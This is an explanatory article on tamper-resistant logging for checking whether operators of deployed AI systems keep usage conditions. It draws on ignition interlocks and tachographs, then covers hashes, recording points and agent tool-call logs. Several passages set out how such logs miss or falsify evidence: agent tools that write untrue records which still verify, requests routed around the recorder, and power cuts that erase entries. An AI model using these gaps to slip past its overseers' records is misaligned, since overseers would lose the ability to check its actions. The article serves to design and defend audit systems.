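# Tamper-resistant logging for verifying usage conditions on deployed AI systems

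## Usage conditions, and what a log can prove about them

AI models usually come with *usage conditions*, which are limits set by law, contract or licence on who may use an AI system, where, how or for what purpose. For example, a statute may forbid some uses, and a licence may restrict who can log in or which country the model may run in. Whoever sets a condition will want to know whether the user complies, but usually cannot observe the use directly. Tamper-resistant logging is one way to check compliance. The system records its own use as it happens, in a form that makes later changes hard to make or hard to hide, and an outsider examines the record afterwards.

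Verifying usage conditions involves four parties. The *provider* supplies the AI model. The *operator* is the organisation that uses it and must follow the usage conditions. The *verifier* must decide from the evidence whether the operator complied, and may be the provider itself, a regulator, a court or an auditor. The *custodian* stores the log, or the data needed to check it. One organisation can fill two of these roles, but some combinations are risky. For example, an operator that is its own custodian can edit the evidence about itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for checking what runs inside an AI data centre, requires the verifier to check that the party under examination could not tamper with the evidence and that the claims based on that evidence are accurate.

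### Why a promise is no evidence

An operator's signature on a usage policy that forbids surveillance does not help a verifier determine whether the operator intends to comply or has complied, because even an operator that plans to break the policy will sign it if refusing means it would lose access to the model. The policy does define what counts as a breach and give the provider grounds to end the contract. But Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, an analysis of the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies, argues that enforcement in practice depends on the technical controls a provider can maintain after deployment, and that by the time a provider ends the contract, the forbidden conduct has already happened.

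An operator's own log is better evidence than a promise, but perhaps only slightly. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct does not prove it. They searched sixteen frameworks for building AI agents (systems in which a model calls tools and acts over many steps) for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the running software itself wrote. Language models read the source code, and models from two vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, but no human re-checked this particular finding.

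The law does not close the gap either. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I. It also points out that Article 12 does not name the records that would settle any given claim. A software developer promoting his own checking tool goes further in *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a community post on a European Commission website. He argues that a record only its author can vouch for is mere documentation, and that the Act in effect requires evidence a stranger can test. This is an interpretation of the Act rather than its text, but it describes the verifier's position well.

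### Sorting conditions by what somebody would have to observe

Whether a better log would help depends on the condition, because different conditions call for different observations.

| What the condition limits | Example | What somebody would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system | Only trained staff may use it | The person or account behind each request |
| Where it runs | Only in data centres in one country | The location of the machines |
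| What content passes | No requests for weapon designs | The text of requests and answers |
| What procedure people follow | A doctor signs off each diagnosis | The approval, its time and what it covered |
| For what purpose | No use for marketing | The reason for the request |

The last row differs from the others because a reason is not an event with a time that a machine can record. Content is a mixed case because a log can record the text, but somebody still has to judge whether it falls in the forbidden class.

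An invented deployment will make this concrete. A government agency sends 10 million requests a month to a language model, on three conditions:

- (a) only listed accounts may use the model;
- (b) a person approves every outgoing action, such as an email that the model sends;
- (c) the agency does not use the model to track named individuals.

The agency is the operator, and the company that supplies the model is the provider.

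Condition (a) concerns a definite event. Every request arrives under some account, the login system can record which one, and the verifier can compare the entries with the list. The entries can't establish who used an account, because two clerks who share a password produce the same entries as one clerk. The condition's wording seems to allow for this, since it refers to "accounts" and not "persons".

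Condition (b) involves two events, an approval and an action, and the log has to link them. Zhao works through a hypothetical case of a firm with nearly the same rule, that a person approves every external email. An AI agent sends an email with an attachment to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery. But the firm's written policy requires that, before the email is sent, a separate authorisation server issue a grant that names the recipient, identifies the attachment and has been approved by a signed-in person. The server's log contains no such grant. If that log is complete, the email contradicts the firm's claim, even though a user clicked to confirm.

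Zhao proposes specifying four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding compliance. Condition (b) might then read, "every outgoing action in March has an earlier approval by a signed-in person, in the authorisation server's log, that names the recipient and the content". A verifier can check this condition but not what the approver understood, because an official who approves two hundred emails without reading them leaves the same entries as one who reads every line.

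### Condition (c) and the problem of purpose

A press officer preparing a meeting with a city councillor might ask for a summary of everywhere the councillor has appeared in public since January. An official who is tracking the councillor might send the same request from the same account, in the same words, and would get the same answer.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, studied this problem for medical records, where the law allows staff to use a patient's data only for certain purposes. Their starting point is that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor cannot see the planning, but can ask which behaviour it might have produced. Write log⁻¹(ℓ) for all the courses of behaviour that could have left the log ℓ, and behv\*(p) for all those that somebody might show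 who planned as well as possible for purpose p and took no superfluous steps. The audit then turns on whether the two sets overlap, that is, on whether

log⁻¹(ℓ) ∩ behv\*(p) = ∅.

An empty overlap proves a violation of a rule of the form "only for p", but compliance with a rule of the form "not for p". If the sets do overlap, the auditor learns little under an "only for p" rule, because the same behaviour may also serve another purpose. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with such a rule. Under a "not for p" rule, an overlap proves neither compliance nor violation.

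One example is a physician who may forward X-rays only for treatment and who owns a private practice that analyses them for a fee. In nine cases out of ten, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis. If the log shows that he forwarded one of these X-rays, he broke the rule, because no sensible treatment plan includes a step that only delays the diagnosis. If the X-ray was unclear, forwarding it is equally consistent with treatment and with profit, so the auditor cannot tell from the log whether he broke the rule.

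Condition (c) is a "not for" rule, so a log can sometimes show that the agency complied. If the model had spent the month translating tax forms, those requests would not fit any plan for tracking people. But an agency that deals with citizens will put names into many of its 10 million requests, and each of those could be part of such a plan. The method also needs a model of everything the operator could do and how far each step serves each purpose. The physician example needs only six states, but nobody has drawn up such a model for free text on any subject.

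The agency could instead attach a stated purpose to each request, such as "benefits enquiry". *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) notes that such schemes usually treat a purpose as a bare identifier with no defined meaning. The label then only repeats the operator's promise with each request. The wording of a condition can make this worse. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" in a prohibition can make compliance depend on how the parties characterise a use, whatever its effect. If condition (c) forbade only intentional tracking, the agency could describe a list of someone's movements as the by-product of a broader task.

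### Four questions about any log

A verifier who receives the agency's log has four things to find out:

1. Is each entry true?
2. Is each entry unchanged since the system wrote it?
3. Is anything missing?
4. Do the entries settle whether the agency kept the condition?

Cryptography can establish whether the log entries are unchanged. It gives at most partial help with the other questions, because of the limits of its two basic tools.

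A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a mathematical function computes from a file of any length. NIST, the US standards institute, requires hash functions to make it infeasible to find an input that yields a given hash, or two inputs that yield the same one. Anyone who kept the hash of a log entry can therefore recompute it later and compare the two to see whether the entry has changed, even by one character.

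A *digital signature* is a value that the signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message. A valid signature does not show whether the message is true.

Neither tool stops anybody from altering a file. A log is *tamper-resistant* if it is hard to alter, for example because it sits in a locked server room, and *tamper-evident* if a later check can detect an alteration, for example by using a stored hash. People often use the first term for both, as in "tamper-resistant logging", and a good system has some of each. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) claims only tamper-evidence for its logging library, which puts the hash of the previous entry into each new one. The library's check caught every change in 2,000 randomised trials of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries. The paper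 adds that somebody who controls the storage could alter an entry and then recompute all the hashes after it. An outside party must already hold a recent hash to catch that, and if one does, the verifier can know that the entries are unchanged.

A hash chain can't show that log entries were true when they were written. Dai and colleagues added one to the coding tool aider's own records, then made the tool write false ones. In fourteen runs it left out the model's reply, and in fourteen others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed verification, as they should have, because nobody had changed them after the tool wrote them. An entry in the agency's log that names an approving official would also pass if the software had filled in the name itself.

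Missing entries are harder to detect than the usual definitions suggest. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a definition of tamper-evident audit trails under which later modification, deletion and gaps are all detectable. This is true only of entries that once existed. If the log has entries 1 and 3, the verifier knows that 2 is gone, but a request that never received a number leaves no gap. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, accordingly describe a verified trail as complete "relative to the stored log".

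Zhao proves this point, and the agency's case can illustrate the proof. If the agency sends 10 million requests in a month and logs them all, its log is identical to the one it would have if it had also sent one more request over a connection that bypasses the log. Every hash and signature verifies in both cases. A rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both, so it cannot safely be used to declare that the agency kept its conditions throughout. Omissions can also occur without bad intent. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified research tool SWE-agent with one vendor's model, and in 19 of 28 runs the tool's record lacked tool calls that the model had made. The tool had rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

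Whether the entries settle the condition also depends on the wording of the condition. Zhao allows three verdicts, *supported*, *contradicted* and *undecidable*, and some are easier to reach than others. For condition (b), a single authentic email with no matching approval in a complete approval log contradicts the agency's claim. To support the claim, the verifier needs a matching approval for every outgoing action and independent grounds for believing that no action went unrecorded. For condition (c), the verdict on the councillor's summary would be undecidable even if the log were true, unaltered and included every request.

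## Two working precedents: the alcohol ignition interlock and the tachograph

Authorities have used logs for decades to check conditions on the use of machines, most visibly in road vehicles. An *ignition interlock* is a breath tester wired to a car's ignition that keeps the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. Courts and licensing authorities mostly order it for people with drink-driving convictions. A *tachograph* records how long the driver of a lorry or coach has been at the wheel. Both devices rely on a *sensor*, which here means anything that turns use of a system into a signal about compliance.

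The parties from the agency example have rough counterparts in the interlock case. The driver is the operator, bound by the condition not to drive after drinking. The licensing authority is the verifier, and the device's manufacturer is usually the custodian.

### How the interlock works

The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Frequently Asked Questions About IIDs* (2025) describes the breath test. The driver switches on the device and blows into it in a pattern that depends on the brand. One brand requires a hum, and another requires a short inhalation in the middle. Sensors check the temperature, humidity and flow of the breath, and the tone of the hum, to make sure that the breath comes from a person.

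The device then compares the alcohol reading with a *set point*, which is 0.02% in Wisconsin. This is a quarter of the 0.08% limit that nearly every US state applies to ordinary drivers. If the reading is at or below the set point, the driver has two minutes to start the engine. If it is higher, the engine will not start, but the driver can keep trying until a five-minute timer runs out.

A driver who passes could still drink on the road. The device therefore requires another test within five minutes of the start, and more at random intervals of 5 to 30 minutes. A driver who fails a retest takes a confirmation test, and failing that too is a violation. The horn honks and the hazard lights flash until the driver passes a test or turns off the engine. For safety reasons, the device never stops a running engine.

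The *Ignition Interlock Program Best Practices Guide* (2023), published by AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle authorities, contains model regulations requiring the device to log every attempted and actual start, how long the car ran, any sign of tampering, and the time, result and a photograph for each breath sample. Logging attempted starts gives the log *refusal records*, entries showing that the system received a request and declined it. If the device logged only actual starts, a driver it repeatedly blocked would leave the same kind of log as one who never drank.

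The driver must also bring the car to a service centre at least every 30 days under the model regulations, every 60 days in Wisconsin and every 90 in Arizona. A technician recalibrates the sensor, downloads the data and looks for signs of interference. AAMVA advises against calibration by post, because somebody has to look at the wiring. Under its model rules the device also locks if the driver misses the visit or if the event log is more than 90 percent full, so a driver can't keep driving until the memory runs out.

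The results then go to the licensing authority. AAMVA's model rules give the service centre 24 hours after a download to report any evidence of tampering, and the manufacturer must preserve that evidence until the authority releases it. But where the authority relies on service visits for the data, it may learn of a tampering attempt weeks later. Arizona shortens the delay by having the device transmit test results and violations directly, according to Arizona DOT's *Certified Ignition Interlock (CIID)*.

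### Custody and tampering

The driver never holds the official record. Under AAMVA's model rules, the manufacturer stores the photographs and their data for three years, although some authorities collect the data themselves. This comes close to *independent custody*, in which the record is held by a party that is not controlled by the operator or anyone else with a stake in the result. A conflict-of-interest rule supports this independence by barring service centres from installing or servicing an interlock on a vehicle that they or their employees own.

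The manufacturer has some financial interest in the outcome, though. The driver normally pays for the device, so a company known for leniency might attract customers. A manufacturer could also gain from reporting more violations. According to Arizona DOT's *Do you monitor the interlock?*, violations can extend the requirement by six to twelve months, which probably means more months of fees. As a check on the manufacturer, AAMVA's model rules let the authority test devices itself, examine the manufacturer's management software and revoke the certification the manufacturer needs to do business.

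Physical measures protect the device between visits. Service centres must keep drivers from watching the installation, so that drivers do not learn how to undo it. This makes the device tamper-resistant. The 2018 edition of AAMVA's guide also recommends sealing every connection with a type of seal that only the manufacturer uses, and inspecting the seals at each visit. A driver can still break a seal, but the technician will see that it is broken, which makes the device tamper-evident.

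A driver whose device has locked may need to reach a service centre, so some vendors issue a code that permits one trip. The code only restores the breath test, which the driver still has to pass. The 2018 guide recommends that the log record each override separately and that the manufacturer be able to name the person who authorised it.

### When a blocked start counts against the driver

Two authorities can look at the same log and reach different verdicts, as the rules in Wisconsin and Arizona show.

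| Event | Wisconsin | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test before the start | Not a violation | Two samples over the legal limit are a violation, or one if the driver is under 21 |
| Failed or missed retest on the road | Violation if the driver also fails the confirmation test | Violation after three missed retests in a row on one drive |
| Tampering | One attempt triggers a seven-day deadline for a service visit | Violation |
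| Missed service visit | The car locks if the driver misses that seven-day deadline | The licence is suspended and the whole interlock period starts again |

WisDOT ignores failed starts because the device "is simply doing what it is supposed to". The driver must not drive after drinking, and a driver whose car did not start has not driven. A failed test may still breach separate probation terms. In many US states, by contrast, a failed attempt can lengthen the driver's time on the interlock. AAA (2026), the American motoring association, recommends extending the interlock period for anyone who tries to drive after drinking, and removing the device only after a set number of days without violations.

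There are good reasons to be cautious about counting failed starts. Mouthwash, hand sanitiser and some foods can trigger the sensor, and Arizona DOT advises drivers to wait 10 to 15 minutes after using them. Most blocked starts also involve low readings. AAMVA reports 30.77 million blocked events at 0.02 or above in the United States between 2006 and 2022, of which 4.57 million were at or above 0.08, the usual legal limit for other drivers. A penalty for each failed start might also encourage drivers to borrow another car, which would leave no entry.

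But *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, a review of the research, finds substantial evidence that drivers with more blocked starts are more likely to reoffend after the interlock is removed. An authority can therefore use blocked starts to decide, for instance, who needs treatment, without treating each one as an offence. An authority overseeing an AI model will likewise have to choose whether to treat refused requests as offences or only as information.

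Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, discuss a stricter use, in which the driver keeps the interlock until several months pass without a positive test. Because a driver could meet that condition by leaving the car parked, they would not accept an empty log as a clean one. They would also require evidence of continued driving, such as odometer readings or a minimum number of breath tests.

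Arizona similarly penalizes missing records more heavily than failed tests. A driver who fails tests may have the interlock period extended, but one who skips the calibration visit or disconnects the device early loses the licence for a time and must restart the whole period. If the penalty for a missing record were lighter than for a failed test, any driver with something to hide would prefer to have no record.

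### Repeat offences before and after removal

Researchers have mostly judged interlocks by recidivism, the share of drivers who are caught drink-driving again. Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* (2004) reviewed one randomised trial and ten other controlled trials. In the randomised trial, drivers in the interlock group reoffended about a third as often as the control group while the interlock requirement applied (relative risk 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.63). The review found no evidence that the benefit continued after the device was removed, and rated most of the studies as less than high quality.

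That trial took place in Maryland, where Beck, Rauch and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers with multiple alcohol offenses*, randomly assigned 1,387 repeat offenders to a one-year interlock programme or to the usual supervision. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* reports that 17 of 698 drivers in the interlock group reoffended, against 46 of 689 in the control group. Many in the interlock group never had the device. According to Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, an entry in a register of crime-prevention programmes, 14% failed to comply and another 23% signed a waiver stating that they owned no car. The trial still included these drivers in its results, so it measured the effect of the whole programme rather than the device alone.

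Elder and colleagues added four newer studies to the eleven in the Cochrane review. Across the nine earlier studies that compared drivers with and without an interlock, the median relative risk of reoffending was 0.25 with the device in the car and 0.93 after its removal. Most of these studies compared drivers who had accepted an interlock with drivers under licence suspension. At the outset, interlock users tended to be older and to earn more, though some groups of them also had worse records. Elder and colleagues think this bias is small compared with the effect. The randomised trial gave comparable results, and reoffending among interlock users rose sharply after the device was removed, which a difference in character between the groups would not explain.

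*Do alcohol control policies work?*, a later review of reviews, called the evidence only "possibly beneficial" because it rated the review by Elder and colleagues as at high risk of bias and found that their review had not taken enough account of the limits of observational studies.

The main exception on lasting effects is a second Maryland trial, reported in *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions* (Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues, 2010). The trial randomly assigned 1,927 repeat offenders and doubled the length of the programme to two years. The risk of another offence was 36% lower in the interlock group during those two years and 26% lower in the two years afterwards, although only 56% of the group had an interlock for the full period. A meta-analysis by WSIPP, a public policy institute in Washington State, also found that the effect on repeat offenders shrank by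 38% after removal but did not disappear. A longer programme may therefore have some lasting effect on drivers' habits, but most studies suggest that the interlock works mainly by physically preventing people from starting the car after drinking.

These results come from police and court records, not the device's own log. The records include arrests in borrowed cars, which the device's log would miss, but they leave out impaired driving that doesn't lead to an arrest. AAMVA cites an estimate that a person can drive impaired more than 80 times without being arrested. The comparison between the groups is therefore valid only if police catch impaired drivers in both groups at about the same rate.

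There is less evidence on crashes. Elder and colleagues found three studies, and in one, from Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks had more than three times the crash risk of those with suspended licences. Their risk of single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, was about the same. Their overall risk was probably higher because people who are allowed to drive do so more. So drivers can comply with a condition on drinking while road injuries, the harm the authority ultimately wants to prevent, rise or fall for other reasons.

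### What the breath sensor misses

An interlock measures only alcohol, so a driver who has taken sleeping pills or cannabis will pass. It also measures anyone's breath, not just the driver's. When Elder and colleagues wrote, the federal specifications provided no definite way to identify the person blowing, so a sober passenger could blow for the driver. Required breathing patterns make this harder because an untrained helper will often fail, and random retests mean that the helper has to ride along.

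Cameras address the problem more directly. Under AAMVA's guide, the technician takes a reference photograph at installation, and the authority can compare the pictures from each test with it. The camera should also photograph the driver's seat when a driver misses a retest, and detect when somebody covers it, turns it away or unplugs it. Arizona treats blocking the camera as circumvention and also adds a GPS receiver. AAMVA considers GPS useful for investigating tampering but warns that it may affect privacy rights.

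The log is complete, at best, for one vehicle, so none of this helps if the driver takes another car. Elder and colleagues cite evidence that access to a second vehicle did not greatly weaken the interlock's effect, but drivers can also avoid the interlock altogether. In New Mexico, offenders could do so by claiming that they had no car or agreeing not to drive. Although the state had extended the requirement several times, by 2006 only a quarter of the people it arrested for drink-driving had ended up with an interlock. Addressing this requires measures outside the device. Maryland, for example, prints the restriction on the licence in bold red letters, so that a police officer who stops the driver in an ordinary car can see the breach.

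### The tachograph and its second source of motion data

Authorities use tachographs to enforce limits on working time. Regulation (EC) No 561/2006 allows most lorry and coach drivers in the EU nine hours of driving a day, or ten hours twice a week, and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A sensor at the gearbox sends pulses to a recording unit in the cab while the vehicle moves. The driver inserts a personal smart card, which links the driving time to a name. The unit also records any driving without a card.

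Unlike the interlock, the tachograph blocks nothing and only leaves a record that inspectors act on later. Its protective measures are otherwise similar to the interlock's. Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 requires approved workshops to seal the equipment and inspect it at least every two years, and requires member states to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies. Custody is weaker in one respect, because the transport company downloads and keeps the files despite having an interest in what they show. Inspectors can compensate for this by reading the unit and the driver's card directly at the roadside, and by checking the digital signatures on the downloaded files, which reveal later edits.

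The best-known fraud therefore targets the sensor rather than the files. A driver places a strong magnet next to the gearbox sensor, the pulses stop, and the unit records a rest period while the lorry is travelling at 80 kilometres an hour. The entries are authentic and unaltered but false, like the records that Dai and colleagues made a coding tool write.

The European Commission responded with Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009 of 16 December 2009, which required tachographs from October 2012 to check the motion sensor's data against at least one independent source of information about the vehicle's movement. The smart tachographs that new vehicles have carried since June 2019 use satellite positioning as an independent source. A magnet at the gearbox disrupts the motion sensor but not the satellite receiver, so the two sets of data conflict and the unit records the conflict as an event.

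Such an event shows that something is wrong but not what. A lorry on a ferry, for instance, is moving according to the satellites while its gearbox is still. The second source also doesn't help against every fraud. If a driver who has used up his hours continues on a colleague's card, both sources correctly show a moving lorry, but the driving is recorded under the wrong name. An independent source helps only with the fact it measures, so the interlock needs a camera to establish who blew, and the tachograph needs an inspector to compare the card with the driver's face.

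### Why one sensor goes so far

Both devices monitor a single activity, driving, and measure a physical quantity closely related to the condition being verified. Lawmakers wrote the rules in terms of alcohol levels and driving hours, so the verifier can compare a number in the log with a number in the rule, even though breath alcohol is not the same as impairment and a stationary lorry does not prove that its driver is resting.

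Early interlock designers tried to measure impairment directly. Elder and colleagues describe prototypes such as the "Quick Key", which tested the driver's reaction time before the car would start. Human performance varies so much that these devices wrongly flagged many sober drivers, so designers turned to breath alcohol instead. It is a less direct sign of impairment, but a machine could measure it reliably.

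The analogy with AI fits some conditions better than others. The agency's rule that only listed accounts may use the model resembles the tachograph's driver card, and it has the same weakness when somebody borrows a colleague's credentials. The rule against tracking named individuals has no counterpart to breath alcohol, because no meter attached to the model would distinguish the press officer's use from that of the official who is tracking the councillor.

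## What is recorded, and at which point in the system

A request to a language model passes through several programs, often on machines that belong to different organisations, and a recorder can be placed at any of them. Its position determines which facts reach the log and who could prevent them from being recorded.

### The path of one request

Suppose an official at the agency types, "Find the councillor's next public event and email her office to propose a meeting there." The chat program sends this text to a *gateway*, a server that checks the official's login and forwards requests to the provider. A *safety filter* compares the text with a set of rules and lets it through or blocks it. The model then replies with a *tool call*, structured text that specifies an action, in this case a web search. Software at the agency runs the search, since the model can't do so itself, and returns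 the result. The model drafts the email and makes another tool call to send it. Under condition (b), a person must approve the email before it goes out.

| Point | What a recorder there can capture | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat program | What the official typed and saw | Requests from other programs | Agency |
| Gateway | Account, time, request and final answer | Requests that take another route, and which model version ran | Agency |
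| Safety filter | The verdict and the rules behind it | Everything after the verdict | Provider, agency or both |
| Model server | Model version, full input and output, proposed tool calls | The person behind the request, and whether a tool call ran | Provider |
| Tool software | The action as it ran, and any approval given there | Requests that led to no action | Agency |
| Outside system, such as a mail server | The delivered email | The request behind it, and whether an AI wrote it | Agency or a third party |

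No single recording point is enough to check all three conditions. Checking condition (a) requires knowing the account, which the gateway has but the model server may lack, because many organisations send all their requests under one shared access key. Checking condition (b) requires a record from the tool software, where an action can be matched to its approval. A recorder placed after the safety filter also misses every blocked request.

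Small differences in a recorder's position can also change what it captures. In the runs by Dai and colleagues, SWE-agent left the model replies it rejected out of its own records. A recorder at the model server would have captured them.

The agency controls most of these points, so a record kept by the provider is a valuable second source. If both parties log the same request number, a verifier can match their entries. If a request appears only in the provider's log, either it bypassed the agency's recorder or the agency removed the entry. This check is unavailable if the agency runs the model on its own servers, because the agency then controls nearly every point in the table.

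### The fields of an entry

To check the agency's conditions, a verifier needs entries with at least these fields:

- a request number that links entries from different recorders;
- the time;
- the account;
- the model version;
- the policy version, meaning the version of the rules that the safety filter applied;
- the decision to allow the request, block it or send it to a person;
- any tool action, with its exact parameters;
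- any human approval, with the approver's identity, the time and what the approver saw.

Some of these fields are easy to fill in wrongly. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that logs each decision to allow or block a request. It preserves the user, model and time that the calling program reports but does not authenticate them, so any errors are preserved too.

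The policy version is easier to secure. Suppose the agency changes its filter rules on 14 March but forgets to change the version number. A verifier reading the log would then conclude that the old rules applied all month and judge later decisions against the wrong text. Beshane's prototype avoids this by hashing the rules themselves and running exactly the text it hashed. A verifier with a copy of the rules can recompute the hash and confirm which ones applied, as long as nobody has replaced the prototype's code.

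*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, recommends that an approval include a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. Otherwise the software could simply fill in an approver's name.

### Full text, a hash or metadata only

For each request, the agency can store the full text, a hash of the text, or only *metadata*, such as the time, the account and the name of the tool. This choice hardly affects whether condition (a) can be verified, but it matters a great deal for verifying the other two.

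| Condition | Metadata only | Metadata and a hash | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Only listed accounts | The verifier can compare each account with the list | Same | Same |
| (b) A person approves each outgoing action | An approval came before each email, but perhaps for a different text | The approved text and the sent text were identical | The verifier can also read what the person approved |
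| (c) No tracking of named individuals | At most a suspicious pattern, such as many searches from one account | Nothing more until somebody produces the text | The verifier can look for names and judge the requests, though the purpose may stay unclear |

Hashes work best for condition (b). If the approval and delivery entries contain the same hash, the verifier can tell that the approver and the recipient had the same text, without reading the email. The comparison fails if anything changes the text on the way, such as a mail server adding a footer. Even the same data can yield different hashes if two programs format it differently, for example with the fields in another order. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore convert each entry to a format with fixed rules for field order and number encoding before hashing it.

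For condition (c), a hash is useful only while somebody keeps the text. If the agency deletes the text, the hash shows that a request existed but not what it contained. As with Arizona's interlocks, the operator should therefore face a heavier penalty for a missing text than for one that shows a violation.

As Beshane warns, hashing also cannot hide a field with few possible values. Anyone with the log could hash the question "Where was [name] last week?" for each city councillor and check whether any result matches an entry. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this guessing, but somebody must then keep that value for the verifier.

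Bindschaedler and colleagues keep hashes and metadata in the log and the full text in a separate store, where each entry is encrypted with a different key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and check that the decrypted text matches the logged hashes.

Privacy is a stronger reason than storage cost for keeping less, because a full log of an agency's requests contains much of what citizens have told it. Storing the full log is cheap. If a request and its answer average 10 kilobytes, the agency's 10 million requests take up 100 gigabytes a month, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

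### Storing the entry before releasing the answer

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and moves it to the disk some seconds later. If the gateway releases an answer in the meantime and the power fails, the official has the answer but the log has lost the entry. The agency sends about four requests a second on average, so if the system wrote to disk every 30 seconds, one power cut could erase about 120 entries. The numbering might not reveal the loss, because after a restart the log would continue from the last entry on the disk. An operator could also cut the power on purpose to get rid of an entry.

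The gateway should therefore release the answer only once the entry is on disk. A crash between the two steps leaves an entry for an answer that nobody received. This is less serious than a missing entry, which a verifier would have no reason to ask about, because the surplus entry is there for the verifier to question.

Two cases need more than one entry. Many chat programs display an answer word by word as the model produces it, so the gateway can't store the whole answer before it releases the first word. It can store the request and the filter's decision first and add the answer at the end. For an action such as sending an email, the tool software should store the approval and the intended text beforehand, and the result afterwards. If a crash leaves an approval without a result, the verifier knows to check the mail server.

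Beshane's prototype lets its user choose how long to wait for an entry to be saved. In the fastest mode, it hands the entry to the operating system and continues without waiting for it to reach the disk. In the two slower modes, it forces the entry onto the disk before continuing. Every mode returns a *receipt*, a signed proof that the log contains a particular entry, with a field showing whether the entry had reached the disk. A log kept in the fastest mode therefore can't be presented as a durable one, as long as the signing software sets that field correctly.

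Beshane measured the difference on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, using four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes. In the fastest mode, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Forcing each entry onto the disk cut this to about 240 requests a second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. Adding workers left throughput near 243 requests a second, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. The delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

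The agency could easily tolerate a slowdown of more than a hundredfold. Its requests would average about 16 a second even if they all arrived during working hours. A language model often takes seconds to answer, so hardly anyone would notice another 16 milliseconds.

The prototype also stops accepting requests if it fails to write an entry. A full disk could therefore shut down the agency's AI service, which gives the agency a reason to prefer a more lenient design. AAMVA's model rules for interlocks similarly require the car to be locked when the log is nearly full. After a restart, the prototype checks that the entry numbers have no gaps. This check took about one second for 100,000 entries, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of entries, so checking a month of the agency's requests might take a minute and a half.

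These figures call for some caution. Beshane tested a single pattern-matching rule on one machine, with no model and no network. An earlier paper on the same system had described logging in the background, and the released code did not reproduce the paper's performance claims. For the redesign, Beshane registered the benchmark in advance and had the test software hash the source code, so that any change to it would invalidate the results. These steps make the new figures more credible, although they still come from the system's developer.

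Anyone holding a receipt can demand the matching log entry, but the agency's staff have little reason to expose a gap in the agency's log. The provider has more reason to do so, and it could refuse to run the model until it has a receipt for the request.

### Logging what agents do

An agent can turn one instruction into hundreds of tool calls. If the official asks for a meeting with every councillor this month, the conversation may consist of only that instruction and a closing message that the meetings are in the calendar. The agent may also have searched for each councillor's whereabouts, read several calendars and sent dozens of emails. A log of the conversation alone would omit the emails and searches, even though condition (b) applies to every email and the searches may be the best evidence on condition (c).

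Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore log each tool call as a separate entry with eight parts:

1. the action that the model proposed;
2. the rules that applied to it, with their version and verdict;
3. any human approval;
4. the command that actually ran;
5. its effects, such as a returned value or an error;
6. the documents and earlier results that the agent used;
7. the versions of the software involved;
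8. for a task that another agent delegated, who asked and with what authority.

Recording the proposal separately from the command helps to locate a fault. If the model proposed an email to the councillor's office and the message went to a newspaper, the error lies in the software between the proposal and the command. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it. None of the eight parts is set aside for the account that gave the original instruction, so the agency would have to add one for condition (a).

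The recorder can complete an entry only after the tool has run, because the entry includes the tool's effects. A crash just after an email goes out could therefore erase the whole entry, including the approval, unless the agency has already stored the approval separately.

The researchers tested the recorder mainly on simulated agents that made up to 10,000 tool calls. Recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and each entry used 512 bytes instead of 272. They also replayed five real SWE-agent sessions, with 38 tool calls in total, and found a smaller overhead of about 14 microseconds. Those sessions were coding tasks without approvals or delegation, so the parts of the entry that matter most for condition (b) have been tested only in simulation.

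To test tamper resistance, the researchers edited, deleted and swapped entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. They also created a second version of the log that split off from the original. The full system detected every change, but it detected the second version only by comparing it with short summaries of the original that the recorder had published on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

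Separate fields also made the log easier to search. The researchers planted an attack and looked for the rule check that applied to it. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. The researchers devised the attack and the searches themselves, and a mature logging product would probably do better than their plain text file.

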